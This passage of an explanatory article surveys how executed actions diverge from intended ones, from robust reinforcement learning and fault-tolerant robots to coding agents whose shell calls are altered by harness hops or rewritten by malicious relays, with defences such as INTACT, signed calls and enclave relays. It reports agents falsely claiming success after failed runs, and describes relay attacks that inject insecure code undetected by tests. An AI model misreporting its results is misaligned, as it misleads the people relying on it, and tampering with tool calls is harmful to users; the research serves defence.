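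These tests depend on the attacker not knowing the watermark. Satchidanandan and Kumar also assume an honest actuator, a secure network and a machine whose equations are linear and known. Parameshwaran and colleagues don't require known equations, but they assume that the attacker cannot observe the watermark and that the joint sensors are trustworthy. Stuxnet had taken over the computers that issued the commands, so a watermark generated on those computers would probably have been useless. The tests also cannot distinguish a malicious sensor from a broken one.

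### Planning for actions that may fail

An agent that cannot diagnose its faults can still choose actions that allow for them. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two versions of this problem. In both, an adversary tries to minimize the agent's reward, and a number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's power.

In the probabilistic version, the executed action is the agent's own with probability 1 − α and the adversary's with probability α. This resembles a sudden push. In the noisy version, the adversary perturbs every action, and the executed action is

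(1 − α)a + αā

where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. If the agent steers 10 degrees to the right, the adversary steers 10 degrees to the left and α is 0.1, the car turns 9 − 1 = 8 degrees to the right. This resembles a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavy load.

In a related idea from game theory, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that a player's strategy should remain a good choice even if every player might occasionally make an unintended move, as if their hand had trembled.

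To see how α changes a plan, consider an agent that can reach a goal by taking four steps along the edge of a cliff. Reaching the goal is worth +10 and falling is worth −10. There is also a detour that is worth 8, because it takes longer, and on which no action can cause a fall. In the probabilistic version, the adversary steps over the edge whenever it gets control. The agent survives all four steps with probability (1 − α)⁴, so the short route is worth

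10(1 − α)⁴ − 10(1 − (1 − α)⁴) = 20(1 − α)⁴ − 10.

Without errors, the short route is worth 10, and the agent should take it. At α = 0.01 it is worth 9.2, which is still better than the detour, but at α = 0.1 it is worth only 3.1. Both routes are worth 8 near α = 0.026, so an error rate of less than 3 percent per step is enough to change the best plan, because the risk accumulates over the four steps.

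For larger problems, a planner can work backwards from the end with an equation from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*:

V(s) = (1 − α) max_a Q(s, a) + α min_b Q(s, b)

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of executing action a there and continuing from the resulting state. On the cliff with α = 0.1, the state before the last step has a value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. The state before that has a value of 0.9 × 8 − 1 = 6.2, and the two before it, going backward, have values of 4.58 and 3.12.

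The equation also shows why the agent never needs to randomise in the probabilistic version. Either its own action or the adversary's takes effect, so each side can pick its best action without considering the other's choice at that step. In the noisy version the two actions combine, so the adversary's best push depends on the agent's action. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent may do better by choosing at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, so that the adversary cannot prepare for a particular action.

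Their method for solving the probabilistic version exactly requires knowing the rewards and how the world responds to each action. In 2023, Liu and colleagues showed that an agent can learn the solution efficiently without this knowledge. It practises in a simulator that, with probability α, replaces the agent's chosen action with the worst one found so far. To get within ε of the best achievable value, the agent needs a number of practice episodes roughly proportional to SAH³/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better even when actions are always executed as intended, so allowing for errors adds little to the practice needed. The proof covers only problems with few enough states to list, which excludes most robots.

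Liu and colleagues also mention an example without motors, in which a system recommends medication but the patient may refuse the drug, forget it or take too much. The same mathematics applies because the recommendation is the intended action and whatever the patient does is the executed action.

### Whether worst-case planning is too cautious

Planning for the worst case can make an agent too cautious when the fault comes from a worn motor rather than an adversary. Suppose a replaced action sends the agent over the cliff edge only one time in four and otherwise does no harm. The short route is then worth 20(1 − α/4)⁴ − 10, which is more than the detour's 8 until α reaches about 0.10. At α = 0.05, the short route is worth 9.0, but an agent that plans for the worst case values it at 6.3 and takes the detour, losing about one point.

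Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that caution can reduce performance less than this example suggests. They trained simulated robots against an adversary, then tested them with random errors. In most of the tasks, these robots did better than robots trained without an adversary, even when there were no errors. Facing an adversary during training may keep a robot from relying on movements that only work under perfect conditions, and it also makes the robot try more things. On one task, robots trained on the probabilistic version beat ordinary ones even without the random exploration that such training normally needs.

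This benefit depends on a weak adversary. On the task Tessler and colleagues studied most closely, making a one-legged robot hop, the probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. On another task, balancing a pole, training on the probabilistic version gave worse results than ordinary training. They suggest that the adversary may have been strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance the pole at all, or that the settings, which they had tuned on the hopping robot, may not have suited this task.

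The experiments support using a weak adversary in training, but they don't establish that agents should plan for the worst. Worst-case planning makes more sense against tampering, because an attacker chooses the most harmful action. For wear and accidents, agents plan better with an estimate of which errors are likely. Xu and colleagues describe a middle course, "distributionally robust" methods, which plan for the worst of a range of plausible probability distributions. When applied to uncertainty about how the environment behaves, these methods produce less cautious policies than methods that ignore probabilities.

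### Robots that adapt to failed joints

A robot that can work out which fault it has doesn't need to guard against all of them. In 2026, several groups trained walking robots and robot hands to identify their faults from their recent commands and movements.

*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) uses the loss-of-effectiveness model. A neural network estimates each joint's health, defined as 1 − λ, from the last ten observations and commands. The controller receives these estimates, so it can shift effort from weak joints to strong ones. The paper compares this design with an ordinary controller and with one trained on the same faults but given no health estimates. All the tests were in simulation, and they measured total reward for the walking robots and success rate for the arm.

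| Task with damaged joints | Ordinary controller | Trained on faults, no health estimates | Trained on faults, with health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged Go2, flat ground | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Two-legged Cassie, flat ground | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Practice with faults brought large gains when the controller also had the health estimates. Without them, it brought small gains on two of the arm's tasks and didn't help with stacking cubes. A single estimate for the whole robot recovered only part of the benefit, since the controller needs to know which joint is weak. But the controller without the estimates also lacked the ten-step history used to compute them, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explicit diagnosis is better than giving the controller the history.

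Deng and colleagues' robot hand suggests that an explicit diagnosis isn't always necessary. Their design adds a second network that corrects the commands of a controller trained without faults. The second network has a memory and receives the gap between the commanded and measured joint angles, but no input identifies the fault. Adding it raised the success rate from 87.73 to 91.26 percent with faults and from 97.46 to 99.11 percent without them. A single network trained directly on the faults, with the same inputs, reached only 87.98 percent with faults. The combined design also ran on a real hand with faults injected by software, but the controllers turned a cube at different speeds even before the faults began, so those trials don't show which controller tolerates faults best.

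A controller may need only a short history of observations to infer a robot's faults. Gravina and colleagues trained a controller for a 68 kg four-legged robot, which is too heavy for the quick corrective steps that keep smaller robots from falling. In simulation, adding one past observation to the current one gave most of the improvement in the controller's ability to infer the robot's hidden condition, including its faults. Longer histories added little, since two successive observations are enough to show how the robot moved after a command. The real robot kept walking on flat ground when a knee motor suddenly lost power.

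Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, diagnose faults explicitly, using a detector that examines recent movements and selects one of several specialist controllers. They tested it on a real Go2 robot. With both hind legs switched off, the robot pulled itself across flat ground with its front legs. When they restored one hind leg, it crossed rocky terrain on three legs. In simulation, the specialists helped most with the most severe fault, where dragging the body requires very different movements from walking.

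But each kind of fault needs a specialist with its own training. Turrisi and colleagues used more than 16,000 simulated robots, about 4,000 for each of four conditions, and they expect training to be less efficient with more conditions. A controller that takes continuous health estimates doesn't need a separate specialist for each fault, but it can only represent faults that fit its formula. Zhang and colleagues leave locked joints and delays to future work.

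## Tool calls that change by accident

A weak motor that turns a command of 1.0 into 0.6 still produces something close to the intended action, but a small error in a text command can have a much larger effect. A shell command that loses one quotation mark may write to the wrong file or do nothing, and simple subtraction can't measure how far the executed action differs from the intended one.

In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,864 bug reports for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and traced 25 percent of them to the stage that runs commands. That figure includes every kind of bug at that stage, not only altered calls, and excludes changes nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues measured altered calls directly in October 2026.

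### The issued call as the intent

Yang and colleagues define "intent-execution correspondence" as a match between the executed action and the action that the issued call denotes under the tool's contract. The contract is the set of rules in the tool's description, such as which shell will run the command, that the model is given. For a shell command, the action consists of the program, its arguments in order, the operators that join programs, the working folder, the relevant environment settings and the input. For other tools, the action consists of the argument values.

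The contract settles some cases that would otherwise be unclear. The coding agent Aider asks its model for Bash commands but runs them with `/bin/sh`, which on some Linux systems is dash, a smaller shell. If a valid Bash command fails in dash, the path has changed the action. If Aider had asked for dash commands, the same failure would have been the model's mistake.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) uses the similar phrase "intent-execution gap" more broadly. In one of its examples, a model intends to replace a single occurrence of a function call, but the harness silently replaces every match. Under the narrower definition, this is a divergence only if the tool was described as replacing one occurrence. The paper's phrase also covers misleading results, as when a harness shortens a long output and removes the failed test that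 the model needed to see.

### One command through five hops

Suppose a model writes `python -c 'print("hi")'` to run a one-line Python program. The harness passes the command to Windows PowerShell 5.1 as a single argument, as Codex does.

| Hop | What happens | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tool serialization | The harness decodes the tool call | `python -c 'print("hi")'` |
| Host wrapper | The harness starts PowerShell with the command | `python -c 'print("hi")'` |
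| Shell parse | PowerShell splits the command into a program and its arguments | `python`, with `-c` and `print("hi")` |
| Process interface | PowerShell joins the arguments into one string, and Python's start-up code splits it again | `-c` and `print(hi)` |
| Target parser | Python interprets the second argument as code | An instruction to print a variable called `hi` |

The executed action first differs from the intended one at the process interface. Python stops with an error because no variable called `hi` exists. The error makes the failure easy to notice, but its message misleadingly suggests that the model forgot the quotation marks.

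A change at one hop can hide a change at a later one. Aider, for example, starts PowerShell by appending the command to `powershell.exe -Command`, and PowerShell strips the quotation marks at the host wrapper as it starts. If an engineer repaired only that hop, the process interface would strip the quotation marks instead, and the engineer would see no improvement.

Yang and colleagues found four ways in which a hop changes a call:

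- **Quote consumption.** A second parser removes quotation marks that belong to the text, as in the Python command.
- **Re-expansion.** A program replaces text that the agent meant literally. In an interactive Bash session, for example, `!x` stands for an earlier command that began with x.
- **Truncation.** Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, can cut off a quoted argument after 8,186 characters and merge pairs of backslashes. The older Windows interpreter cmd.exe ends a command at its first line break.
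- **A changed number of arguments.** A hop splits one argument into several or drops one. PowerShell 5.1 drops empty arguments, so a program called with `'' a b ''` receives two arguments instead of four.

Upgrading PowerShell doesn't remove all of these. Microsoft documents that on Windows even version 7.3 uses the old rules by default for cmd.exe and batch files. Developer tools such as npm start through batch files on Windows, so commands to them can still change by accident.

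None of the harnesses that Yang and colleagues measured changed a call at the tool-serialization hop, but changes can happen there too. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which tests agents on building financial models, describes a proxy server that repackaged large tool arguments in non-standard ways. The researchers wrote code to unpack them, but one call arrived in a form the code didn't recognise. The tool wrote an empty file and returned a message that it had written 0 bytes. The divergence was silent in that the agent got no error, although the byte count showed that the file was empty.

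### Observing a hop without running the command

Running a recorded call again to find out where it changed can be unsafe, because the command may delete files or send messages. The second run also may not behave like the first. The usual log doesn't show where the change happened either, because it leaves out what each hop received.

Yang and colleagues keep the harness's real way of starting the shell but replace the part that would carry out the command with a "witness" that only reports what it received. For Bash, they put the witness in a file and set BASH_ENV to that file's name, so Bash runs it before the command it was given. The witness reports the command exactly as Bash received it and exits before the command starts. At the process interface, they replace Python or Git with a program that prints its arguments.

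*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a simpler record, a log of the arguments and results of selected functions inside the harness. Such a log can show a change that the harness makes, but probably not one that occurs after the harness passes the command to the shell.

Once a witness has reported the received text, someone has to decide whether its meaning changed. Comparing the sent and received texts character by character gives false alarms. In Bash, `"a\\b"` and `"a\b"` are the same word, so merging the backslashes is harmless. In a Python program, the same change turns the folder path `"C:\\new"` into `"C:\new"`, which contains a line break because Python interprets `\n` as one. Yang and colleagues run both texts through the receiver's own parser and compare the results. Of 35 pairs of sent and received texts that had the same effect, character-by-character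 comparison wrongly reported 15 as changed.

In a test of the parser comparison, Bash executed 262 of 297 altered commands differently from the originals, and the comparison detected all 262. Another test injected 168 faults at known hops. Of these, 30 changed what the program received. The method identified the correct hop for all 30 and raised no alarm for the other 138.

### How often calls change

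The main sample contains 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows, in 261 working sessions by six developers at one company. Yang and colleagues first picked out the 11,982 calls whose text put them at risk. A Bash call was at risk if it was at least 1,000 characters long or contained a pair of backslashes or a heredoc (a block of text embedded in a command). A PowerShell call was at risk if it passed a program a fixed argument that was empty or contained a quotation mark, a backslash or a space.

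| Agent and shell | Calls at risk | Changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Git Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, PowerShell 5.1 | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex, PowerShell 5.1 | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| Total | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The 1,199 changed calls are 10.0 percent of the calls at risk and about 2.5 percent of all calls. They occurred in 65 sessions, a quarter of the total, so a developer could work for some time without seeing one. Long sessions were much more likely to contain one, with changed calls in 23 of the 27 sessions that had at least 100 Bash calls.

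The true rate in this sample is somewhat higher because the replay used the shortest text that Claude Code wraps around a command. The wrapper in a real session is sometimes longer, which leaves less room before Git Bash cuts the command off. The logs contain error messages from 231 calls that failed only because of a longer wrapper. Including them would raise the rate to about 3 percent of all calls.

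Of the 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran without a repair, 535 (80.7 percent) produced no error. In the replayed sample, all 11 commands that had been cut short and still ran failed with an error. Errors were still hard to interpret. Of the 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, 306 were valid commands that the path had damaged, but every message presented the problem as an error in the agent's own text.

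These rates may not hold for other developers. Two developers from outside the company contributed 1,921 Windows calls, of which 657 were at risk. Seven calls changed, all silently. That is about 1 percent of the calls at risk, a tenth of the rate in the main sample, and 0.4 percent of all calls. The rate probably also depends on how an agent writes its commands, because a longer command has more text for a hop to damage. SyFI's *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (2026) reports an average of 5.62 programs per Bash command for Claude and 1.53 for Codex.

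On Linux, calls usually arrived intact. Four harnesses changed no call in 80 runs with difficult test arguments, and the study's breakdown by harness lists no Linux changes for Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code, OpenCode, DeepSeek Harness or Gemini CLI. The two outside developers also contributed 161,214 Codex calls on Linux, and none changed. These agents pass the command to Bash as an argument, and Linux delivers that argument without parsing it again.

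The four harnesses that changed calls on Linux all handle the command in some other way first. Aider sends it to `/bin/sh`. OpenHands escapes special characters, and SWE-ReX splits the command and rejoins the parts with semicolons. Terminus-2 types the command into an interactive session, so a tab triggers Bash's automatic completion and an exclamation mark can recall an earlier command. In public test runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness, 245 batches of typed text contained a tab or a risky exclamation mark, and 186 of those batches changed.

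Yang and colleagues also found this problem outside shells. They tested 22 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other programs, and ten changed at least one test argument. On Windows, for instance, a request to write a file called `a:b` stored the text in a hidden stream attached to a file called `a`, and the server reported success.

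### What an altered call costs

To measure the consequences, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from the kinds of change they had observed. It includes 67 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one piece of text. In the risky version, the text triggers a change on some paths, while in the control version it doesn't. It also has 135 "chains", questions that take three to seven tool calls to answer, with later calls using the results of earlier ones. Four language models attempted the tasks over six paths.

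Agents reported success in 665 of the 949 runs that failed on risky tasks or multi-line programs. This count includes failures from any cause, so it doesn't show how much altered calls add to a model's general tendency to claim success. The Git task with the lost quotation marks is clearer evidence, because the models' commands were correct and about half of the runs still ended with a false report of success.

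A change that causes an error can take more effort to deal with than a silent one, because the agent starts rewriting a command that was right. In another task, 15 models had to run a test file called `test_app (v2) & more.py`. Thirteen correctly put quotation marks around the name, but the path the command took to PowerShell removed them, and PowerShell rejected the `&` as a misplaced operator. The first command failed in all 45 runs, and a typical model used 1.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as it did on Linux.

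Across the whole benchmark, agents used 2.4 times as many tokens per passed task on the original paths as on the repaired ones. For chains on the path that appends the command to `-Command`, the ratio was 12.3. Yang and colleagues divide all tokens used by the number of tasks passed, so these ratios reflect extra failures as well as longer runs. In the developers' real sessions, agents recovered from 162 of the 306 loud failures by trying again, gave up on 30 after further attempts, and never retried 114.

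The path can also reverse the ranking of two models. When the tools took their arguments directly as structured data, without a shell, Qwen2.5-72B answered 29 more chains than Hermes-3. On the two PowerShell paths, it fell two and three chains behind. Repairing those paths put it ahead again, but by only five and four chains. Most of the original lead therefore disappeared for reasons other than altered calls, perhaps because Qwen2.5-72B was worse at writing shell commands. Each model attempted each chain once, so differences of a few chains are weak evidence about which model is better.

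### Repairing the hop

Yang and colleagues' repair tool, INTACT, delivers the command through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse. Adding more quotation marks may not work, because the next parser may remove or misread those too. For Claude Code's Bash tool, INTACT saves the command in a file and tells Bash to run the file in the same shell process, which keeps the working folder and settings unchanged. For PowerShell's start-up, it encodes the command in Base64, which uses only letters, digits and a few symbols, so the encoded command contains no quotation marks.

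PowerShell 5.1 offers no such channel when it starts another program, so INTACT writes each fixed argument by the rules the receiving program will use to read it. It doubles any backslashes directly before a quotation mark, then adds one more backslash before the mark. In the earlier example, `print("hi")` becomes `print(\"hi\")`, which Python's start-up code turns back into `print("hi")`.

If no safe form exists, INTACT refuses the call and reports to the agent what did not run and why. For example, it refuses multi-line commands for cmd.exe because cmd.exe would drop everything after the first line. A refusal uses up one of the agent's attempts, but without it, the executed action would differ from the intended one and the agent would get no warning.

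Yang and colleagues tested the repair by replaying recorded actions, so the models could not behave differently. The recordings came from pairs in which a model had passed the control version and failed the risky one. Of the 173 such losses that involved a changed call, 137 (79.2 percent) became passes once INTACT repaired the path. None of the 187 losses without a changed call became passes, which is good evidence that the repair acts only on the path. Of the 36 changed-call losses that remained, 22 failed at an action that no hop had changed, and in 12 the agent had given up after a misleading error.

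The replay also confirmed that a fault at one hop can hide a fault at another. On the path that appends the command to `-Command`, repairing the process interface alone recovered none of the 69 losses, repairing the host wrapper alone recovered 31, and repairing both recovered all 69.

Yang and colleagues then had three models attempt the tasks from scratch, with either INTACT or one of several alternatives. Gupta and colleagues' approach gives the agent fuller feedback after each command, including its status, exit code and error text. Another gives the model a description of the path in advance, and a third runs each command from a temporary file. The numbers below are tasks passed by the three models combined.

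| Path and task | No repair | Fuller feedback | Path described | Temporary file | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell, single argument: pairs (of 201) | 104 | 101 | 85 | 103 | 129 |
| PowerShell, single argument: chains (of 405) | 35 | 45 | 35 | 39 | 74 |
| PowerShell, appended: pairs (of 201) | 26 | 23 | 25 | 103 | 127 |
| PowerShell, appended: chains (of 405) | 9 | 8 | 5 | 39 | 74 |
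| Claude Code's Bash tool: pairs (of 201) | 109 | 104 | 112 | 125 | 125 |

Using a temporary file worked as well as INTACT for Claude Code's Bash tool, where INTACT uses the same method. The temporary file had almost no effect on the single-argument path, because PowerShell still damaged the arguments when it started the next program. Fuller feedback helped little or not at all.

In a further test, the agent saw both the command it had sent and the command that arrived, along with the name of the hop that changed it. For the two Qwen2.5 models, this made no statistically significant difference to the number of chains answered. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot repair the path from inside and that the harness has to do it. Users and developers don't always agree on where the fix belongs. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) found that users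 often ask for safeguards in the harness, while developers may attribute the problem to the model.

INTACT also worked outside the benchmark, whose risky tasks came from changes its designers already knew about. In the last three weeks of the main sample, it rerouted 3,577 of the developers' calls, including 227 that would otherwise have changed. The version for Claude Code added about 4 milliseconds per call.

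### Whether a model can compensate

Stronger models can sometimes work around a faulty path between their command and its execution if they know about the fault beforehand. Li and colleagues tested this in QuoteBench, a set of 56 tasks that each require one Bash command. Their experiment places the model's whole command inside `bash -c "..."` without escaping anything. This adds one extra parser, much like the second shell that a command passes through on its way to a remote machine.

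Take the harmless command `echo "hello world" > out.txt`, which should write two words to a file. With the extra parser it becomes:

`bash -c "echo "hello world" > out.txt"`

The outer shell pairs the quotation marks differently from how the model intended. It passes `echo hello` to a new shell as the command to run, and the rest, `world > out.txt`, as that shell's name. The new shell prints "hello", creates no file and returns a success code.

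Li and colleagues ran each recorded command both directly and through the extra parser, so any difference in outcome came from the parser. Across eight model configurations, 415 commands worked directly, but only 123 of them also worked through the extra parser. Success rates fell by 55 to 73 percentage points. When the researchers sent the same commands through a real connection for controlling remote machines, the losses were almost identical.

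They then told the models about the extra parser in one sentence, with no advice on how to handle it, and asked for new commands. Six of the eight configurations regained between 30 and 61 points. The results for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, show what happened:

| | Run directly | Run through the extra parser |
|---|---|---|
| Commands written for direct execution | 94.6% | 30.4% |
| Commands written for the extra parser | 55.4% | 91.1% |

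The extra parser lowered the score by 64 points, but the model recovered 61 of them by writing its commands differently. An ordinary benchmark would show only a drop from 94.6 to 91.1 percent, because it would run each set of commands only on the path they were written for.

Knowing about the parser didn't help the two weakest configurations, so the models' ranking changed. GPT-5.6-sol was one task behind Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash when commands ran directly and 18 tasks ahead when both wrote commands for the extra parser.

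These results limit Yang and colleagues' conclusion that agents cannot repair the path from inside. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of showing the altered text to two Qwen2.5 models, which were far from the strongest available in 2026. A stronger model might have made better use of that text. The PowerShell paths they studied are also harder to work around than one extra Bash parser.

Relying on the model to compensate is still fragile. GPT-5.6-sol's adapted commands succeeded only 55.4 percent of the time when the extra parser was absent, so an engineer who fixed the path without updating its description would break many of them. The description also has to be exact. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6-sol that its command would go inside single quotation marks, 53 of its 56 commands worked in single marks and only 10 in double marks. A harness can avoid the problem by escaping the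 command correctly, which in QuoteBench gave the same outcome as direct execution for all 448 recorded commands.

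## Tool calls rewritten by intermediaries

Besides the accidental changes just described, a program or person on the execution path can rewrite a tool call on purpose, often with permission. A company's gateway may translate calls from one provider's format into another's. A safety filter may strip out personal data, and a person reviewing a command may correct it before approving it. A dishonest relay can make the same kinds of changes without permission.

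### Authorised edits and the model's record

Anthropic's developer documentation describes how an approver can accept a tool request "with changes", for example by cleaning up a file path, so that the tool runs with the new input. LangChain, a framework for building agents, has a similar option. Its documentation advises developers to keep such edits small, because large ones may lead the model to reconsider its approach, run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

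The trouble probably comes from what the model reads afterwards. In a test from LangChain's code, which Supermodel Tools reproduces, a person edits two weather requests so that they are for New York. The test checks that the model's message contains the edited requests, so on its next turn the model will read them as if it had issued them itself. When a person rejects a call, LangChain labels the message that replaces the tool's output so that a developer's interface can recognise it, but it adds no such label to the output of an edited call.

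Suppose the payment agent issues a transfer of £500 and the manager corrects it to £50 before approving it. If the record keeps only the original call, the model will see a request for £500 and a transfer of £50, and it may send another £450 to make up the difference. If the record keeps only the corrected call, the call and the result agree, but nothing shows the model that it made a mistake. Its earlier reasoning may still mention £500, which could lead it to try again. Anyone who audits the log will also think the model chose the right amount. Recording both calls and who changed the amount would avoid these problems.

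### Why encryption does not protect the call

Encryption protects a tool call only between the two ends of a connection. A relay has one connection to the provider and another to the harness, so it can alter the call after decrypting it. If it changes £50 to £500 before passing the call on, the encryption on both connections still works as designed.

Encrypting everything from the provider to the harness would prevent a relay from rewriting tool calls, but the relay has to read at least the name of the requested model to know where to send a request. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 25 popular agents and chat programs and found that 23 let users supply their own credentials or connect through a service of their choice.

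### How often relays tamper

In the largest survey so far, published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues found nine relays inserting malicious code. One was among 28 relays they had paid for in online shops, and eight were among 400 free ones from public communities. Seventeen relays used Amazon cloud login keys that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet. Using a stolen key doesn't alter a tool call, but it shows that some operators exploit what they can read.

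Short tests may undercount tampering relays. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, some changes appeared only after a period of normal use or only in certain sessions.

An honest operator can also run a compromised relay. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular relay program, which gave them access to every request and response on the affected systems. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy relays to study this risk. The decoys exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions, and 401 sessions were running in a mode that carries out commands without asking the user.

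A newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no confirmed cases of malicious code injection in tests of 20 relays. The researchers ran two rounds of tests, 11 to 18 days apart, asking for code and installation instructions. They screened 3,332 responses and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand.

This result is compatible with the earlier survey. If 9 in 428 relays inject code, a random sample of 20 would contain no such relays about two-thirds of the time. Wu and colleagues also left out relays that required cryptocurrency, a large deposit or a language other than English. Their requests contained no secrets or long histories, and they did not execute any tool calls, so they could have missed tampering that depends on any of these conditions.

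In the first round, four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls to requests in which the user had switched tools off, and 24 of the calls came from one relay. The providers' own services returned none. In the second round, no relay returned such calls. The relays may have added the calls, but the model could also have ignored the setting, or a translation between formats could have dropped it.

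The requests may also have changed on their way to the model. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider did. The extra tokens could come from instructions the relays added or from false accounting.

### What tampering can achieve

Luo and colleagues used their own relay to measure the possible harm. They tested repairs to real bugs in Django, a program for building websites. Public tests, which the developer could see, checked whether each repair worked, and a hidden test checked whether the code was secure.

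Across 60 runs covering 12 bugs and five language models, tampered runs failed the hidden security test in 69.0 percent of cases, compared with 10.5 percent for honest runs. The tampered runs passed the public tests in 51.7 percent of cases, which implies that at least about a fifth of them passed the public tests but failed the security test.

The overlap was much larger on APPS, a collection of programming problems of which each model attempted 100. Of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7 percent had the security weakness, while no untampered solution did. Tampering only lowered the public-test pass rate from 65.4 to 62.4 percent, so a developer relying on those tests would have had almost no warning.

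The problem extends beyond programming. On the Agent Security Bench, which gives agents tasks in ten different roles, tampering redirected the agent in 89.1 percent of cases, compared with 42.6 percent for direct prompt injection. The comparison is uneven, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because prompt injection works only if the model follows the injected instruction, whereas a relay can rewrite the tool call itself.

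Checks on the user's computer help only partly. Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode and found that none stopped any altered calls without extra safeguards. A list of permitted commands and a review by a second language model helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks. Luo and colleagues tried several detectors that inspect the content of a call. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, the best caught 30 percent of the altered calls on APPS and 9 percent on Django. An altered call can look ordinary, so its content may not reveal that someone other than the model wrote it.

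### Signing the call

A digital signature can show where a call came from. The provider makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Luo and colleagues' scheme, sign-c, uses one program beside the provider's model and another beside the agent:

1. The user installs the checking program with the provider's public key and a rule that this provider signs its responses. The key and the rule must arrive by a channel that the relay doesn't control.
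2. When the model responds, the provider's program picks out the fields that determine what will run. These are the tool calls, in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped writing. It leaves out the surrounding prose.
3. It puts these fields into a normal form, a standard layout that removes differences in spacing and in the order of named fields.
4. It signs a short summary of the call and the request that led to it.
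5. The relay forwards the response and may reformat it.
6. The checking program puts the fields it receives into the same normal form, recomputes the summary and checks the signature. It lets the agent act only if everything matches.

The summary is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s identifies the session, t is the turn, q is the request, c is the set of fields to be executed, and κ puts them into normal form. H is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of its input. In practice, nobody can find a second input with the same fingerprint. The session and turn prevent a relay from reusing a call that the provider signed earlier.

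For example, `{"amount": 50, "account": 21}` and `{"account":21,"amount":50}` have the same normal form, so a relay can reformat the first as the second without breaking the signature. Changing 50 to 500 changes the fingerprint, so the signature check fails. The agent's side signs its requests in the same way, so the provider can detect changes made to them on the way to the model.

A missing signature also counts as a failure. Otherwise, a relay could delete the signature and pass off the response as coming from a provider that doesn't sign. Once the rule is installed, a malicious relay can interfere only by refusing to forward the response, which the user will notice.

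In Luo and colleagues' tests, sign-c rejected every altered call. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per request, or 0.0167 percent of the time the model took to respond. It wrongly rejected none of 694 honest responses, but in those tests the relay changed only spacing and the order of fields. Many relays also translate between providers' formats and reassemble responses that arrive in pieces, so the rate of false rejections in ordinary use could be higher.

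A person can safely correct a call after the checking program has verified it, but an authorised safety filter that edits the call earlier will break the signature. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts for such edits. The provider signs its original response, and each trusted filter that changes it signs a receipt linking the fingerprint of the old version to that of the new one. The user's software accepts the final version only if it trusts every signer in the chain. A receipt shows that a particular filter made a change, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the original text or show that the change was reasonable. Guan has tested a prototype only in local simulations.

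### Relays in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues protect the call without help from the provider. Their relay, AEGIS, handles the unencrypted traffic inside an enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot read or modify. The enclave's hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running inside.

The operator publishes the relay's source code. The user, or someone the user trusts, reads the code and builds the program from it to get its fingerprint. At the start of each session, software on the user's computer gets an attestation from the enclave and compares the fingerprint in it with the one from the build. It also checks that the attestation is fresh and belongs to the current connection. It sends the request only after these checks pass. The enclave forwards the request and the response unchanged, and it can contact only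 the providers listed in its code. The operator's ordinary software still handles accounts and billing.

All the attacks that Liu and colleagues describe worked against an ordinary relay, and AEGIS blocked them all. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 2.0 milliseconds came from the enclave and its checks. A one-megabyte request took 52 milliseconds longer.

| | sign-c | AEX | AEGIS |
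|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The provider | The provider and any filter that edits responses | The relay's operator |
| What the user must trust | The provider's key | The keys of the provider and the filters | The enclave hardware and the relay's published code |
| Changes allowed on the way | Spacing and field order | Any change with a trusted receipt | None |
| Can the operator read the traffic? | Yes, unless the user adds encryption | Yes | No, but it can see the size and timing of messages |

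An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone still has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the part that handles traffic to 851 lines to make this practical. When they planted ten flaws in it, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. But a small relay that forwards everything unchanged cannot translate between providers' formats. Researchers have also broken the protection of some enclaves.

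### What a signature proves

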